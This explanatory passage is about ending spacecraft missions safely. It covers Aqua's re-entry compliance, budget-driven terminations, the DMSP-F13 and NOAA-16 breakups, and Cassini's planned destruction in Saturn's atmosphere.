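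The rules can also give odd results. In 2022 Guit compared two end dates for Aqua. If operators shut it down in January 2024, it would re-enter 25.6 years later, in August 2049, but if they waited until August 2026, it would re-enter 23.1 years later, in October 2049. NASA's standard allowed 25 years between shutdown and re-entry, so only the longer mission complied, although it would bring Aqua down two months later. NASA had already given Aqua five waivers in 2013, including one for its orbital lifetime and another for the risk to people from an uncontrolled re-entry. Compliance with a rule is therefore a poor substitute for assessing the danger an old satellite will pose.

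Budget pressure can end a mission long before any of these limits. CNN reported that the carbon-monitoring satellite OCO-2 faced termination with enough fuel to last through 2040. NASA has looked for partners to take over operations of Terra, Aqua and their sister satellite Aura, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks commercial partners for Terra, Aqua, Aura Earth science satellite operations*. Any such agreement would need to specify who updates the disposal plan and who decides when to use the last of the fuel.

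### A battery that burst and a planned plunge

Waiting for a clear sign of trouble can leave operators no time to act. DMSP-F13, a US military weather satellite, had been in orbit for almost 20 years when its power system suddenly heated up on 3 February 2015. Controllers lost control of its orientation, and it broke apart. The US Air Force's investigators traced the probable cause to damaged wiring in a battery charger, which could short-circuit and overcharge a battery until it burst. Trackers later counted more than 140 pieces of debris. Operators might have prevented the breakup by retiring the satellite earlier and disconnecting its batteries, but many older satellites have no way to do this.

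A satellite with energy left on board can still be dangerous after it is turned off. NOAA-16, the weather satellite that lost its solar-power circuits, broke up in November 2015, more than a year after its operators shut it down. Investigators have not publicly confirmed the cause.

Cassini's team planned the end of the mission years in advance. The spacecraft was running out of fuel, and without it operators could not have kept Cassini from eventually hitting Enceladus or Titan. Both moons may have environments where microbes from Earth could survive, so NASA decided to destroy Cassini in Saturn's atmosphere while operators could still steer it. In April 2017 they flew it past Titan, whose gravity bent its path into the gap between Saturn and the rings. After that flyby, Cassini would fall into Saturn in September even if its engines failed or its operators lost contact. It spent the remaining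 five months collecting data from a region that had been too risky to visit earlier, and entered the atmosphere on 15 September.

The Titan flyby removed most of the disposal risk while the spacecraft was still healthy. Operators of a satellite in low orbit can get some of the same protection by lowering it early, because air resistance will then bring it down even if it stops responding. The Europa lander could not leave the surface, so before launch its builders would have to take the steps needed to protect the moon from contamination, and no decision in year thirteen could make up for failing to do so.
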